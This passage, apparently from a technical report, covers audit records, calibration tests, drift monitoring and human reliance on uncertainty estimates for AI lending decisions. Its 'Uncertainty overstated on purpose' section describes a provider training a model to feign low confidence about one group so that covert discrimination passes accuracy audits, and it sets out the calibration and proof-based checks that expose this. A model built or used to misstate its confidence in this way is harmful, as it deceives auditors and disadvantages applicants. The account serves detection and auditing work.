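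The rule assumes that the reviewer can find the right answer at the time of the review. The income is on the tax return, but nobody can look up whether a borrower will default next year, so most of a 14% default risk remains after any review. For such predictions, the lender should ask how much a check would improve its decision. In the ensemble example, a check of the self-employed applicant's accounts that revealed which network was right raised the expected profit by $2,200. An auditor can compare that figure with the price of the check the officer waived. If the tax returns had already shown which network was right, a second check would have added little.

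Regulators have begun to ask for a threshold without saying how to set it. Under PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft European guideline on AI in medicines manufacturing, models that predict or classify should have an appropriate threshold. If the confidence score is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model return "undecided". *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) reports that the guideline was still a draft in August.

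### Correcting a record without overwriting it

Suppose the lender refits its recalibration map in March 2027, and the applicant's raw score of 0.31 now corresponds to a default probability of 19%. If the software replaces the 14% in her file, the officer will seem to have approved a loan above the risk limit. If it keeps only the 14%, a later reader won't learn that the lender revised the estimate. The lender should therefore append a new record, with its own date and map version, and leave the original unchanged. The same applies to factual corrections, such as fixing a misread income.

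*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes that the software seal the decision record when writing it, and put outcomes or new quality measures that arrive later into linked records that carry the original decision's number.

A log can use hashes to detect secret changes. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a text, and almost any change to the text produces a different string. In Ojewale and colleagues' demonstration software, each entry contains the previous entry's hash, and the program includes that hash when computing the new entry's own. If someone changes 14% to 9% in entry 500, the hash of that entry no longer matches the copy in entry 501. A checking program recomputes the whole chain and reports the first mismatch.

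Somebody who controls the entire log can get around this by recomputing every later hash or deleting the last few entries. The remedy is to regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, such as a timestamping service. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) points out that similar methods are older than current AI systems. Solozobov describes a 1999 design by Schneier and Kelsey that protects entries written before a break-in but can't stop the intruder from deleting entries or adding false ones afterwards. An intact chain shows that nobody has changed the 14% since it was recorded, but not that it was well calibrated.

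Version numbers need the same protection. Thousands of entries share the same calibration sets, group tests and map constants, so the lender can keep these in one frozen file per release and write "release 7" in each entry. If the entry also includes the file's hash, a reader can check years later that the file hasn't changed.

### Storage, privacy and length

A numerical model's raw ensemble outputs are small enough to keep. Five probabilities take about 40 bytes per application, or 40 megabytes for a million applications. For a language model, ten complete answers and the scanned documents behind them might take 5 megabytes per application, or 5 terabytes for a million, and they may also contain private details, such as an illness or a divorce.

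Solozobov proposes keeping three levels of record (lightweight, sampled and full) and choosing between them by the risk of the decision and the volume of traffic. This is sensible as long as the model's own confidence does not determine the level, because then the errors the model made with high confidence would leave the least evidence. A lender that uses lightweight records for low-risk cases should still keep full records for a random sample of them.

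He also recommends storing hashes of personal inputs in place of the inputs. An auditor who receives a copy of the tax return can then confirm that the model used it, but can't read the income from the log. A plain hash gives little protection to a number, because there are only a million whole-dollar incomes below $1 million, and a computer can quickly hash them all and look for a match. The lender should add a secret random string to each input before hashing it.

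Data-protection law may also require the lender to erase personal data, which is difficult in a log that nobody may change. The lender can encrypt the data, store it outside the chain, put only the hash in the chain, and destroy the encryption key when it must erase the data. It can then no longer rerun the model for that person, but it can keep the probability and the outcome for calibration tests if the law allows. AESIA adds that somebody must authorise and document each deletion, and that records involved in legal proceedings must stay until somebody authorises their deletion.

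The full entry is also too long for most readers, but the auditor needs the detail, so the lender should store the full entry once and generate shorter versions from it. The officer needs the three sentences on his screen. The applicant needs a plain statement such as "We estimated the chance of default at 14%, below our limit of 17%." The software has to save the exact text or image it displayed, because screen layouts change and regenerating the display from the stored numbers could produce something the officer never saw.

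### A bad entry

Now suppose the file contained only this:

> Application 20417. Approved. Confidence: 0.93.

If 0.93 is a calibrated probability of repayment, the default risk is 7%. If it is the network's raw score for repayment, the lender's map lowers the default risk to about 3%. If it is the model's accuracy on past applications, it provides no estimate of her risk at all. An auditor also can't find out:

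- which model and map produced the figure, and which loans the lender used for calibration;
- over what period the prediction applied, and so which outcome would count against it;
- what limit was in force, and how close the applicant was to it;
- whether equally good models would have given a very different answer;
- whether the application resembled the cases in the training data;
- how uncertain the property value was, or why the officer ordered a survey;
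- whether the officer saw the figure before he made up his mind;
- whether he departed from the software's advice, and why.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may meet part of the EU AI Act's recording requirement and yet be useless as evidence that a person could oversee the decision. Even one more detailed line would help, such as "Probability of default within two years: 7%, calibrated, release 7, limit 17%."

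### Published designs

Several researchers and public bodies have published designs for audit records, for different purposes. Ojewale and colleagues want to reconstruct which language model was live and who approved it. Solozobov's schema covers individual decisions by models, rules or people. *TRUST-ESD* (Qiu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends business strategies, such as how much stock to order, and logs the manager's response. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) offers reusable code for logging what AI agents do.

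| Design | Uncertainty in the record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | No field of its own; a free-form "details" field could hold it | A common format, so two lenders may record it differently |
| Solozobov | Confidence from 0 to 1, overall and per component, with the date of the last calibration | Meaning of the score, interval, target level, calibration set |
| Qiu and colleagues | Width of a conformal interval | Both ends, target level, calibration set |
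| Yu | None in the sample code, which logs time, session, action and phase | Any estimate of uncertainty |
| PIC/S | Confidence score for each prediction during testing | An explicit request for the score in routine use |
| AESIA | "Confidence level" in one of three examples | A definition of the level |

The record in *TRUST-ESD* comes closest to a proper interval, but it stores only the width, which is a serious flaw. The system predicts the median result, which need not lie in the middle of the interval. If the file shows a predicted profit of $100,000 and a width of $40,000, the interval could have been $70,000 to $110,000 or $90,000 to $130,000. An actual profit of $115,000 would fall inside only the second, so an auditor can't calculate coverage without rerunning the model. Storing one more number, such as the lower bound, would solve this.

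Solozobov's schema covers human actions most fully. If a person overrides an algorithm, the record must include the original output, the new one, who changed it, when and why. An optional field gives the time between the output and the person's response, which would show if an officer were approving every loan within four seconds. The schema has no standard field for the officer's judgement before seeing the output. Confidence is not among the ten required fields either. Solozobov judged the schema's feasibility from published speed tests of other logging systems, so its performance in a working bank is unknown.

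He reviewed more than 25 existing formats and describes eight. One, an extension of a standard medical log, stores a confidence score with each result and records whether a radiologist signed off on the finding or ignored it. The other seven cover areas such as permissions, data origins and protection against tampering, and he lists no confidence field for them.

In the demonstration software by Ojewale and colleagues, the component that monitors a live model records the response time, hashes of each request and response, and optionally a short preview of the text. A bank using it as supplied could prove that a stored answer was genuine, but would have to keep the answer itself, and any estimate of its uncertainty, elsewhere. The design lets industries add required fields, so a mortgage version could make the calibrated probability mandatory.

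Compliance checklists are unlikely to reveal that a log lacks uncertainty estimates. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool for finding breaches of the AI Act, lists the mandatory log fields as the system's identity, time, input reference, output, operator and risk flags. Under a security standard quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), logs should record the approver, time, parameters and outcome of critical actions. A log could meet both sets of requirements without including an uncertainty estimate.

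A lender can extend Solozobov's schema instead of designing a format from scratch. The schema accepts additional quality measures, so the lender could add the ends of the interval, the target level, the ensemble members' probabilities and a reference to the release file. The lender would also have to define "confidence score" in writing or leave that field empty.

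## Checking recorded uncertainty against later outcomes

An auditor has the lender's log and, for some entries, the outcome. House valuations are the easiest place to start because the sale price is usually known within weeks. Suppose 1,000 of the logged houses have sold, and each valuation had a 90% interval. About 100 prices should have fallen outside their intervals, but the auditor counts 130.

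### Are 130 misses too many?

If every interval has exactly a 10% chance of missing and the misses are independent, the standard deviation of the count is

$$\sqrt{1{,}000\times 0.1\times 0.9}\approx 9.5.$$

The 30 extra misses are then 3.2 standard deviations, and luck alone would produce that many in only about 0.1% of audits.

This simple binomial test leaves out the luck of the calibration set, which can make all 1,000 intervals slightly too narrow together. For $n$ intervals from a calibration set of $m$ cases, with a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the variance of the count is

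$$n\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(1+\frac{n-1}{m+2}\right).$$

With 999 calibration cases the expression in brackets is almost 2, so the variance nearly doubles.

| Sources of luck included | Standard deviation | How far 130 is above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 sales only | 9.5 misses | 3.2 standard deviations |
| The sales and a calibration set of 999 | 13.4 misses | 2.2 standard deviations |
| The sales and a calibration set of 99 | 31.3 misses | 1.0 standard deviation |

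The right row depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the provider declared that this release covers 90% of prices, the first row applies and the declaration is almost certainly false. The true miss rate is probably between 11% and 15%. If she wants to know whether the lender made a mistake or the market changed, the row for the lender's calibration set applies. With 999 cases, chance would produce 130 or more misses about 2% of the time, which justifies a closer look but is not enough to accuse the lender of a mistake. With 99 cases, chance could easily produce that many misses.

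The dates of the misses can help to separate these explanations. Suppose that the 1,000 sales divide equally into four quarters, with 22, 25, 36 and 47 misses. An unlucky calibration set would have raised all four counts. Here the first two are normal, and the last is more than four standard deviations above the expected 25, even after allowing for the calibration set. Something probably changed in the second half of the year. She should also check how many of the prices fell below their intervals, since only those are dangerous for the lender. (In a slump many prices fall together, so the misses aren't independent and all these margins should be wider.)

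### Testing a log that keeps growing

The auditor would have preferred to notice the change in the third quarter. But if she tests the growing log after every 100 sales, at the usual 5% level, she has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm by the tenth test. If she never stops testing, a false alarm is practically certain. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that classical tests assume a sample size fixed before anyone sees the data, and continuous monitoring violates that assumption. Some monitoring programs limit false alarms within each window of recent data, but false alarms still accumulate over many windows.

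A sequential test keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the auditor looks. Conformal test martingales do this by betting. A program starts with an imaginary stake of $1 and repeats three steps for each house that sells:

1. It places a bet on how the next valuation error will rank among all the errors so far.
2. When the sale price arrives, it calculates the share $p$ of errors that are larger than the new one. An unusually large error has a $p$ close to 0.
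3. It multiplies the stake by the result of the bet. For a bet on large errors, the multiplier is $1.5-p$.

If new houses still resemble the old ones, $p$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The multiplier then averages exactly 1, so the program can't expect to profit. (A gambler's stake in a fair game like this is called a "martingale.") The chance of such a stake ever reaching $c$ times its starting value is at most $1/c$, a result known as Ville's inequality. If the program starts with $1 and raises an alarm at $100, it therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If errors suddenly grow, the stake rises quickly. A $p$ of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45, and thirteen in a row turn $1 into $125.

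Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, tested this on ratings of wine quality. They trained models on white wines, ran the test on more white wines, and then switched to reds. Their program divides its stake between a bet on small values of $p$, a bet on large values and no bet, so the user doesn't have to specify in advance how the errors will change. Signed errors distinguish ratings that are too high from ratings that are too low. With a neural network, the median alarm came at the 55th red wine when they used signed errors and at the 88th when they used absolute errors. With another type of model, it came at the 156th and the 720th, respectively. An auditor who expects a falling market should therefore use signed errors, which she can calculate only if the log contains the valuation itself as well as the size of the interval.

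The method detects changes more slowly the longer it runs. While nothing changes, the program usually loses money, and it has to win back those losses after a change before the alarm can sound. Vovk and colleagues instead compare the current stake with its earlier values, so a rise from $0.001 to $1 counts as much as a rise from $1 to $1,000. This weakens the guarantee, because a false alarm will eventually occur, though on average only after at least a chosen number of cases.

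In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove that the original method's delay in detecting a change can grow in proportion to the number of cases before the change. Their version starts a new bet at every case and combines the results, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of that number. In one simulation, it detected the changes that came latest about 350 times faster than the original. The improvement may be smaller on real records, because the simulated data changed once, abruptly, and the cases were independent.

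If nobody reacts to an alarm, the evidence behind it can weaken. In some of Vovk and colleagues' runs, the stake stopped growing because red wines had become typical of the data. The lender should therefore log the stake's highest value so far as well as its current value.

### Harmless and harmful changes

An ordinary conformal martingale reacts to any change, including a harmless one. If the lender starts to receive more applications for standard flats, its valuation errors will shrink, and the alarm may sound even though the intervals are working better. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitoring method for this problem that first gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, then tests whether the new errors are still unusual. In a test on medical spending survey data, with an artificial shift that left coverage at or above 90%, the ordinary martingale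 raised an alarm and the WATCH method did not.

WATCH runs a second martingale that uses only the inputs. If the main alarm sounds and the second martingale stays low, the applicants look the same but the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, as it would if prices fell across the whole city. If both rise, the new applicants differ too much from the old ones for reweighting to work.

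Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with a 2021 method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks the miss rate directly. The table gives the average number of cases between a harmful change and the alarm. The strict rule limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The looser rule required false alarms to be at least 20,000 cases apart on average.

| Dataset | WATCH, strict | Miss rate, strict | WATCH, looser | Miss rate, looser |
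|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times faster under the strict rule. Under the looser one it was only slightly faster on medical spending and no faster on bicycle hire, so a lender that can tolerate an occasional false alarm might reasonably choose the simpler method. For harmful changes the ordinary martingale was also about as fast as WATCH, whose real benefit is that it avoids needless alarms. (The researchers later corrected a theorem in the paper that had lacked a necessary condition. They say the experiments are unaffected.)

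### Outcomes that arrive late

All these tests need outcomes, and Vadlamani and colleagues list delayed or unavailable outcomes among the main difficulties of auditing deployed systems. A default can take two years to appear. If a borrower stops paying after five months, the loan is already a known default, but auditors can't count a loan that is being paid on time as a success until the two years are over. Every loan made last year that already has a final outcome is therefore a default. Using only those loans would overstate the default rate, and counting all the others as repaid would understate it.

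The auditor can compare each group of loans with earlier groups at the same age. Suppose the lender made 1,000 loans in October 2025 with an average stated default probability of 14%, so it expects 140 defaults by October 2027. In earlier years, 30% of the defaults came in the first twelve months, so there should be about 42 defaults by October 2026, give or take 6. A count of 45 would be normal, but 65 would be alarming. The comparison assumes that the timing of defaults hasn't changed. If a new payment holiday lets borrowers skip their first six instalments, a low count after one year means very little.

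Some methods can warn of model failure without outcomes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models as the signal. They report few false alarms when a shift was harmless, and good results on a large set of hospital data. But no method that uses only inputs can detect a change that doesn't affect them, such as interest rates doubling while the applicants' forms look the same as before.

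### Applicants whose outcomes never appear

A lender can't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the lender approves 800, and 80 of those default. It rejects the other 200, whose recorded default risk averaged 25%. The default rate among all applicants would have been 8% if none of those 200 had defaulted and 28% if all of them had. Narrowing this range requires assumptions beyond what is in the log.

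The model predicts 50 defaults among the 200 people it rejected, which would make the overall rate 13%. Using that prediction to fill the gap assumes that the model is right about these people, which is what the auditor wants to check.

A better approach uses approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones. It works only if people with the same recorded inputs have the same risk whether or not the lender approved them, and if the lender approved some people of each type. In practice, when one condition holds, the other tends to fail. If the software applies the 17% limit strictly, nothing outside the record influences the decision, but nobody above the limit gets a loan. If officers can make exceptions, some people above the limit get loans, but perhaps because an officer saw something reassuring and didn't record it. Suppose officers approved 50 applicants with a stated risk of 20%, and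 only 5 defaulted instead of the expected 10. The model may have overstated their risk, or the officers may have picked the safest applicants from a group whose risk the model estimated correctly.

Random approvals satisfy both conditions by design. Suppose the lender had chosen 40 of the 200 rejected applicants at random and given them loans, and 12 had defaulted. At that 30% rate, about 60 of the 200 would have defaulted. Adding the 80 known defaults gives an overall rate of 14%, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The range narrows from between 8% and 28% to roughly between 11% and 17%.

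With a gain of $10,000 on each repaid loan and a loss of $50,000 on each default, these 40 loans would cost the lender $320,000. Twelve people would also default on loans that the lender would ordinarily have refused. Drawing only from applicants just above the limit would cost much less, with an expected loss of $1,100 a loan at a risk of 18.5%. This would test whether the limit is in the right place, but not whether a stated risk of 40% is correct.

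Random checks are less costly where a person can look up the right answer. Suppose the software that reads incomes from tax returns accepts 10,000 readings without review, with an average stated error probability of 3%. If staff review 300 of them at random, at €150 each, they should find about 9 errors if the stated probabilities are accurate. Finding 21 would mean the true rate is about 7%, more than twice the stated one. Without this €45,000 sample, the lender would know the right answers only for the readings it had already considered doubtful. The software should select the sample and log the selection before anyone opens the files. Otherwise staff may skip difficult cases, and the auditor couldn't tell.

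### Reweighting and recalibrating after a shift

When the lender's intervals no longer fit, the best repair depends on what changed. If only the mix of applicants has changed, the lender can reweight its calibration cases. Suppose the 999 calibration sales were 80% flats and 20% rural houses, and new applications are split evenly between the two. The lender gives each flat a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each rural house a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. It sorts the errors as before, but sets the cut-off at the error where the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total, which includes the new property's weight.

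Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced this method and tried it on measurements of noise from aircraft wings. After they changed the mix of test cases, ordinary 90% intervals covered only 82.2% of them. Weighting brought coverage back to 90.8%. It also made coverage less stable from one calibration set to the next, because a few heavily weighted cases now decide the result. They measure this loss by the effective sample size,

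$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of case $i$. For the lender, 999 sales count as only about 640. An auditor who tests the reweighted intervals should allow for a calibration set of about that size.

The lender can calculate the weights from application forms alone, before any of the new houses has sold. But the method works only if a flat or a rural house of a given description still sells for what it used to, and if the calibration set contains every type of house that now appears. The weights must also be accurate. In the wing experiment, the researchers knew them exactly because they had created the shift. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the ratio that determines the weights must be known or well approximated, which is difficult when each case has many inputs.

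If prices themselves have fallen, reweighting old sales doesn't help, and the lender has to recalibrate on recent sales. The Federal Reserve also mentions recalibration. The lender can sort the valuation errors from the last few months and take a new cut-off from them. It has to choose between a small, recent calibration set and a larger, older one.

Default probabilities are harder to repair because recent outcomes are scarce. A map with many steps would mostly fit noise, but the lender can keep the shape of its Platt map and change only the constant. If borrowers with a stated risk of 14% now default at a rate of 18%, raising $b$ from −1 to −0.7 brings the stated risk to about 18%. But if self-employed borrowers have gone from being the risky group to the safe one, the lender has to retrain the model rather than just recalibrate it.

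### Intervals that adjust themselves

Adaptive conformal inference recalibrates after every outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate of 10% with a working rate $\alpha_t$ that changes from case to case:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the rate stays level when one interval in ten misses. If five of ten houses in a falling market sell outside their intervals, the working rate drops from 10% to 8%. With 999 calibration sales, the lender then uses the 920th smallest error instead of the 900th, which makes the next intervals wider.

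The long-run miss rate reaches the target whatever happens to the market, because the working rate can't drift far. If it falls below zero, the method returns an interval containing every possible price, which can't miss, so the rate goes up again. If it rises above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the rate comes down. The average miss rate over $T$ cases is therefore within

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

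of the target. Starting from a working rate of 10%, with a step of 0.005, this is 181/$T$. After 10,000 cases the miss rate must be between 8.2% and 11.8%. After 1,000 cases, the guarantee still allows anything up to 28%.

In practice the method can do much better. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how strongly share prices would fluctuate. During the 2008 financial crisis, intervals with a fixed rate failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive intervals contained the outcome close to 90% of the time, measured over two-year windows. Gibbs and Candès published charts for four shares where the fixed method had clearly failed, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all twelve they examined.

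A larger step size reacts faster to a shift but makes the interval widths jump about. With a step of 0.005, if 30% of intervals suddenly start to miss, the working rate falls by only about 0.1 percentage points per case at first, so dozens of applicants receive intervals that are too narrow. The later paper *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a version that adapts to changes in the size of the shift, and its theory doesn't require knowing that size in advance.

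The guarantee does not apply to any one case. All the misses could fall on rural houses or in a single month, as long as enough hits elsewhere balance them. When the working rate is 8%, the file shouldn't state that this applicant's interval has a 92% chance of being right, because 8% is only the current value of an adjustable setting. Two identical houses assessed a week apart can also receive different intervals because of how other houses sold in between. The log therefore has to include the working rate for each case.

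Adaptive intervals also make the coverage audit less informative. If the valuation model gets steadily worse, the method widens its intervals until about 10% of outcomes again fall outside them, so the auditor's count of misses looks normal. She should examine the interval widths and the working rate instead. A fall in the working rate from 10% to 2% over a year is a clear sign that the model needs attention.

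Late outcomes weaken the method. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) shows that this type of guarantee still holds if the program makes each adjustment when the outcome arrives, but the possible error grows with the maximum delay. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) describes another solution, which rotates cases among several copies of a method so that each copy receives the outcome of its last case before its next one. Either solution could work for sale prices that arrive a few weeks late. With defaults, the lender might process tens of thousands of applications before the first adjustment.

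### Uncertainty overstated on purpose

So far the auditor has looked for honest mistakes, mostly intervals that were too narrow, but a provider can also gain by exaggerating uncertainty. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid lending to a certain group without openly refusing anyone. Its model labels these applicants "uncertain", and the lender puts them through long reviews with heavy demands for documents until many give up. Regulators see few rejections and a policy that looks cautious.

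The researchers show that a provider can train a model to express less confidence about a chosen group while still predicting the right outcome for it. In one test on loan data, the target group was people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home-improvement loan, about 2% of the cases. The model was right about 92% of the time both before and after the manipulation, so an audit of accuracy would not have detected it.

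Calibration does reveal the manipulation, because the model is right about these people far more often than its stated confidence implies. In the loan test, the overall calibration error rose from 0.009 to 0.029, which could pass for an ordinary imperfection, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.11 in the confidence range containing the manipulated cases. The auditor should therefore check each range separately and treat too few misses as seriously as too many. If only 20 of 1,000 prices in one district fall outside their 90% intervals, when about 100 would be expected, someone should explain why those intervals are so wide.

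The lender's own log may not contain the evidence, since applicants who gave up have no outcomes. The provider may also refuse to hand over its model, or report confidence figures that the model never produced. Rabanser and colleagues address these problems with reference data and a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The check has four steps:

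1. The auditor collects reference cases with known outcomes, preferably ones that the provider hasn't seen.
2. The provider commits to its model, which means that it publishes a kind of digital seal and can't swap the model afterwards without detection.
3. The provider runs the sealed model on the reference cases and proves that each output really came from it.
4. The two sides compute the calibration error for each range of confidence inside the proof. The auditor learns only whether every range is within an agreed tolerance.

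For the loan model, this took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per case, so 5,000 cases would take about 35 minutes. For a large image model, the researchers estimate 333 seconds per case, or 19 days for 5,000 cases.

A failed check doesn't prove bad intent, because models are often miscalibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as a reason to investigate further. A manipulated model can also pass the check. The manipulation is hard to detect if the reference data contain few people from the affected group. A group that makes up 2% of applicants would account for only about 100 of 5,000 randomly chosen cases, so an auditor who suspects discrimination against a particular group should deliberately add more of its members. A mild reduction in confidence can also stay within the tolerance, although it is less useful to a dishonest lender. And a proof about the sealed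 model doesn't cover the customers' files unless the provider also proves that the same model produced them.

A provider could also withhold useful information from its model and still pass the calibration check. Suppose the lender stops collecting bank statements from self-employed applicants, and its model gives all of them the group's average risk of 18%. That figure is perfectly calibrated, so it passes the check, but it puts them all above the 17% limit, including those whose statements would have shown they were safe. To detect this, the auditor has to compare the inputs the lender collected for each group.

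## How shown uncertainty changes reliance on predictions

The lender's probabilities and intervals may not improve anyone's decisions, even if an audit finds them accurate. A loan officer who sees "default risk 14%" may ignore the figure or become warier of every prediction, including the right ones. In experiments, showing people probabilities, lists of possible answers or hedged wording often changed how much they relied on an AI system, but much less often made them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

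### How researchers measure reliance

Suppose the lender's software labels the documents that applicants upload, and a clerk accepts or changes each label. Researchers could use several ways to measure the effect of showing the clerk the software's uncertainty.

| Measure | What researchers count | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final labels that match the software's | Whether she would have chosen the same label anyway |
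| Switching | Cases where she first chose another label, then adopted the software's | Whether the switch was an improvement |
| Over-reliance | Wrong labels that she accepts | Right labels that she rejects |
| Under-reliance | Right labels that she rejects | Wrong labels that she accepts |
| Team accuracy | Final labels that are right | Whether the software alone would have done better |
| Self-reported trust | Her rating, for example from 1 to 5 | What she actually does |

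In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) emphasise the difference between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is behaviour. People sometimes have to use a system they distrust, and some trust a system highly because it shares their mistakes. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 peer-reviewed studies that objectively measured whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice, and 20 of those used novices. The design changes tested in these studies improved such reliance in seven cases, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

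Over-reliance figures from different studies may not be comparable. Gor and colleagues report over-reliance of only 1.7% in their trivia tournaments, which means that teams with a right initial answer rarely switched to an AI's wrong one. But the total used to calculate that percentage includes cases where the AI was also right and so could not have misled the team. A study that counted only cases with wrong advice would report a higher figure for the same behaviour.

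### Why less reliance is not better judgment

Suppose the software labels 80 of 100 documents correctly and each document has only two possible labels, so rejecting a wrong label means choosing the right one. Without a warning, the clerk accepts 90% of the correct labels and 90% of the wrong ones.

| | Right labels accepted, of 80 | Wrong labels accepted, of 20 | Final labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
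| No warning | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Warning that makes her accept only 70% of all labels | 56 | 14 | 62 |
| Warning that makes her doubt mainly the wrong labels | 72 | 10 | 82 |

The general warning makes her more suspicious of the labels but no better at spotting errors. It reduces over-reliance from 18 cases to 14, but it also makes her reject 16 more correct labels, so her accuracy falls by 12 points.

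To do better than the software alone, she must correct more errors than she introduces. Right labels are four times as common as wrong ones, so she must reject wrong labels at more than four times the rate at which she rejects right ones. In the last row, she rejects half of the wrong labels and a tenth of the right ones, so the team does slightly better than the software alone. The task is harder with more than two possible labels because she must also find the right replacement.

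Researchers can judge decisions about documents by counting how many were right, but they should judge loan decisions by their expected profit at the time. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who looks at a photograph in which melanoma is the most likely diagnosis. If the patient turns out to have psoriasis, the doctor's judgment may still have been the best one available. Even if psoriasis had been more likely, following up on melanoma could have been right, because missing it does more harm. Similarly, when a loan officer refuses applicants with a calibrated 25% default risk, most of them would have repaid, but at this lender's gains and losses, the loans would still have lost an average of $5,000 each.

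### Showing a probability

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested confidence scores in 2020. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports that people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve. People also struggled with the low-confidence cases themselves, so they had no better answers to replace the AI's.

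Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, also found that showing uncertainty had no benefit to accuracy. In one experiment, 100 people worked on visual puzzles, inferring a missing panel from the pattern of the others. Four groups saw an AI's answers, six of which were right and four wrong, so copying the AI every time would have scored 60%. One of these groups also saw the AI's probability for every option. People without AI help got 24.6% of the puzzles right, and the four groups with help got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The probability group did best, but the differences among the four were not statistically significant.

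A second experiment used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time, and each group had 20 people.

| What people saw | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
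| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The probability group corrected more errors than the answer-only group but followed less of the good advice. Over 100 questions, the first difference gained it 3 right answers and the second lost it 4.5. This looks like the general warning in the clerk's case, although the groups were so small that the pattern may be due to chance.

The group that saw the AI's own explanations did significantly better than the other three. But on the visual puzzles, people who saw such explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest share of any group. This may be because readers can check a written argument more easily against a written question than against a pattern of shapes.

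Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been if software had chosen between the AI's answer and the person's. The software would have accepted the AI's answer whenever the two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and used the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when people saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. This result favours automatic referral over leaving people to interpret the probabilities, although the advantage might shrink with new participants because the calculation reuses answers from the same experiment.

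Telling people the AI's overall accuracy may not help much either. In a smaller study, Cohen and colleagues told 27 people that the AI had been correct about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw its answers, still far below 76%. People who were confident in their own first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it differed.

Experts may rarely use confidence scores. Gor and colleagues studied trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players gave an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer. One of the researchers watched recordings to identify the reason for each decision. The teams cited a confidence score in 2.2% of decisions, and when they followed one they were right 52.3% of the time. They relied on agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of decisions and on their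 own knowledge in 35.0%. Decisions based on their own knowledge were right 92.4% of the time.

Ignoring the scores was probably sensible, because the AI teammates came from different developers and their scores had no common scale. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The team had already correctly answered nitrogen and kept that answer. The researchers did not vary the scores at random, so the tournaments can't show whether teams would have attended more to better-calibrated scores.

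Agreement with one model can mislead people as well. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of cases. A loan officer who sees the predictions of all five networks in an ensemble might similarly pick out the one that supports his first impression.

### Showing a set of possible answers

Prediction sets have better experimental support. Cresswell and colleagues randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and one of three conditions. The tasks were recognising objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in Reddit comments, and classifying names in sentences from Wikipedia. Some people had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely labels, and some saw conformal sets, which were shorter when the model was more certain. The researchers matched the coverage of the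 two kinds of list and told participants the coverage.

| Task | Stated coverage | Effect of conformal sets compared with no help | Effect compared with three-label lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 92% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 98% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

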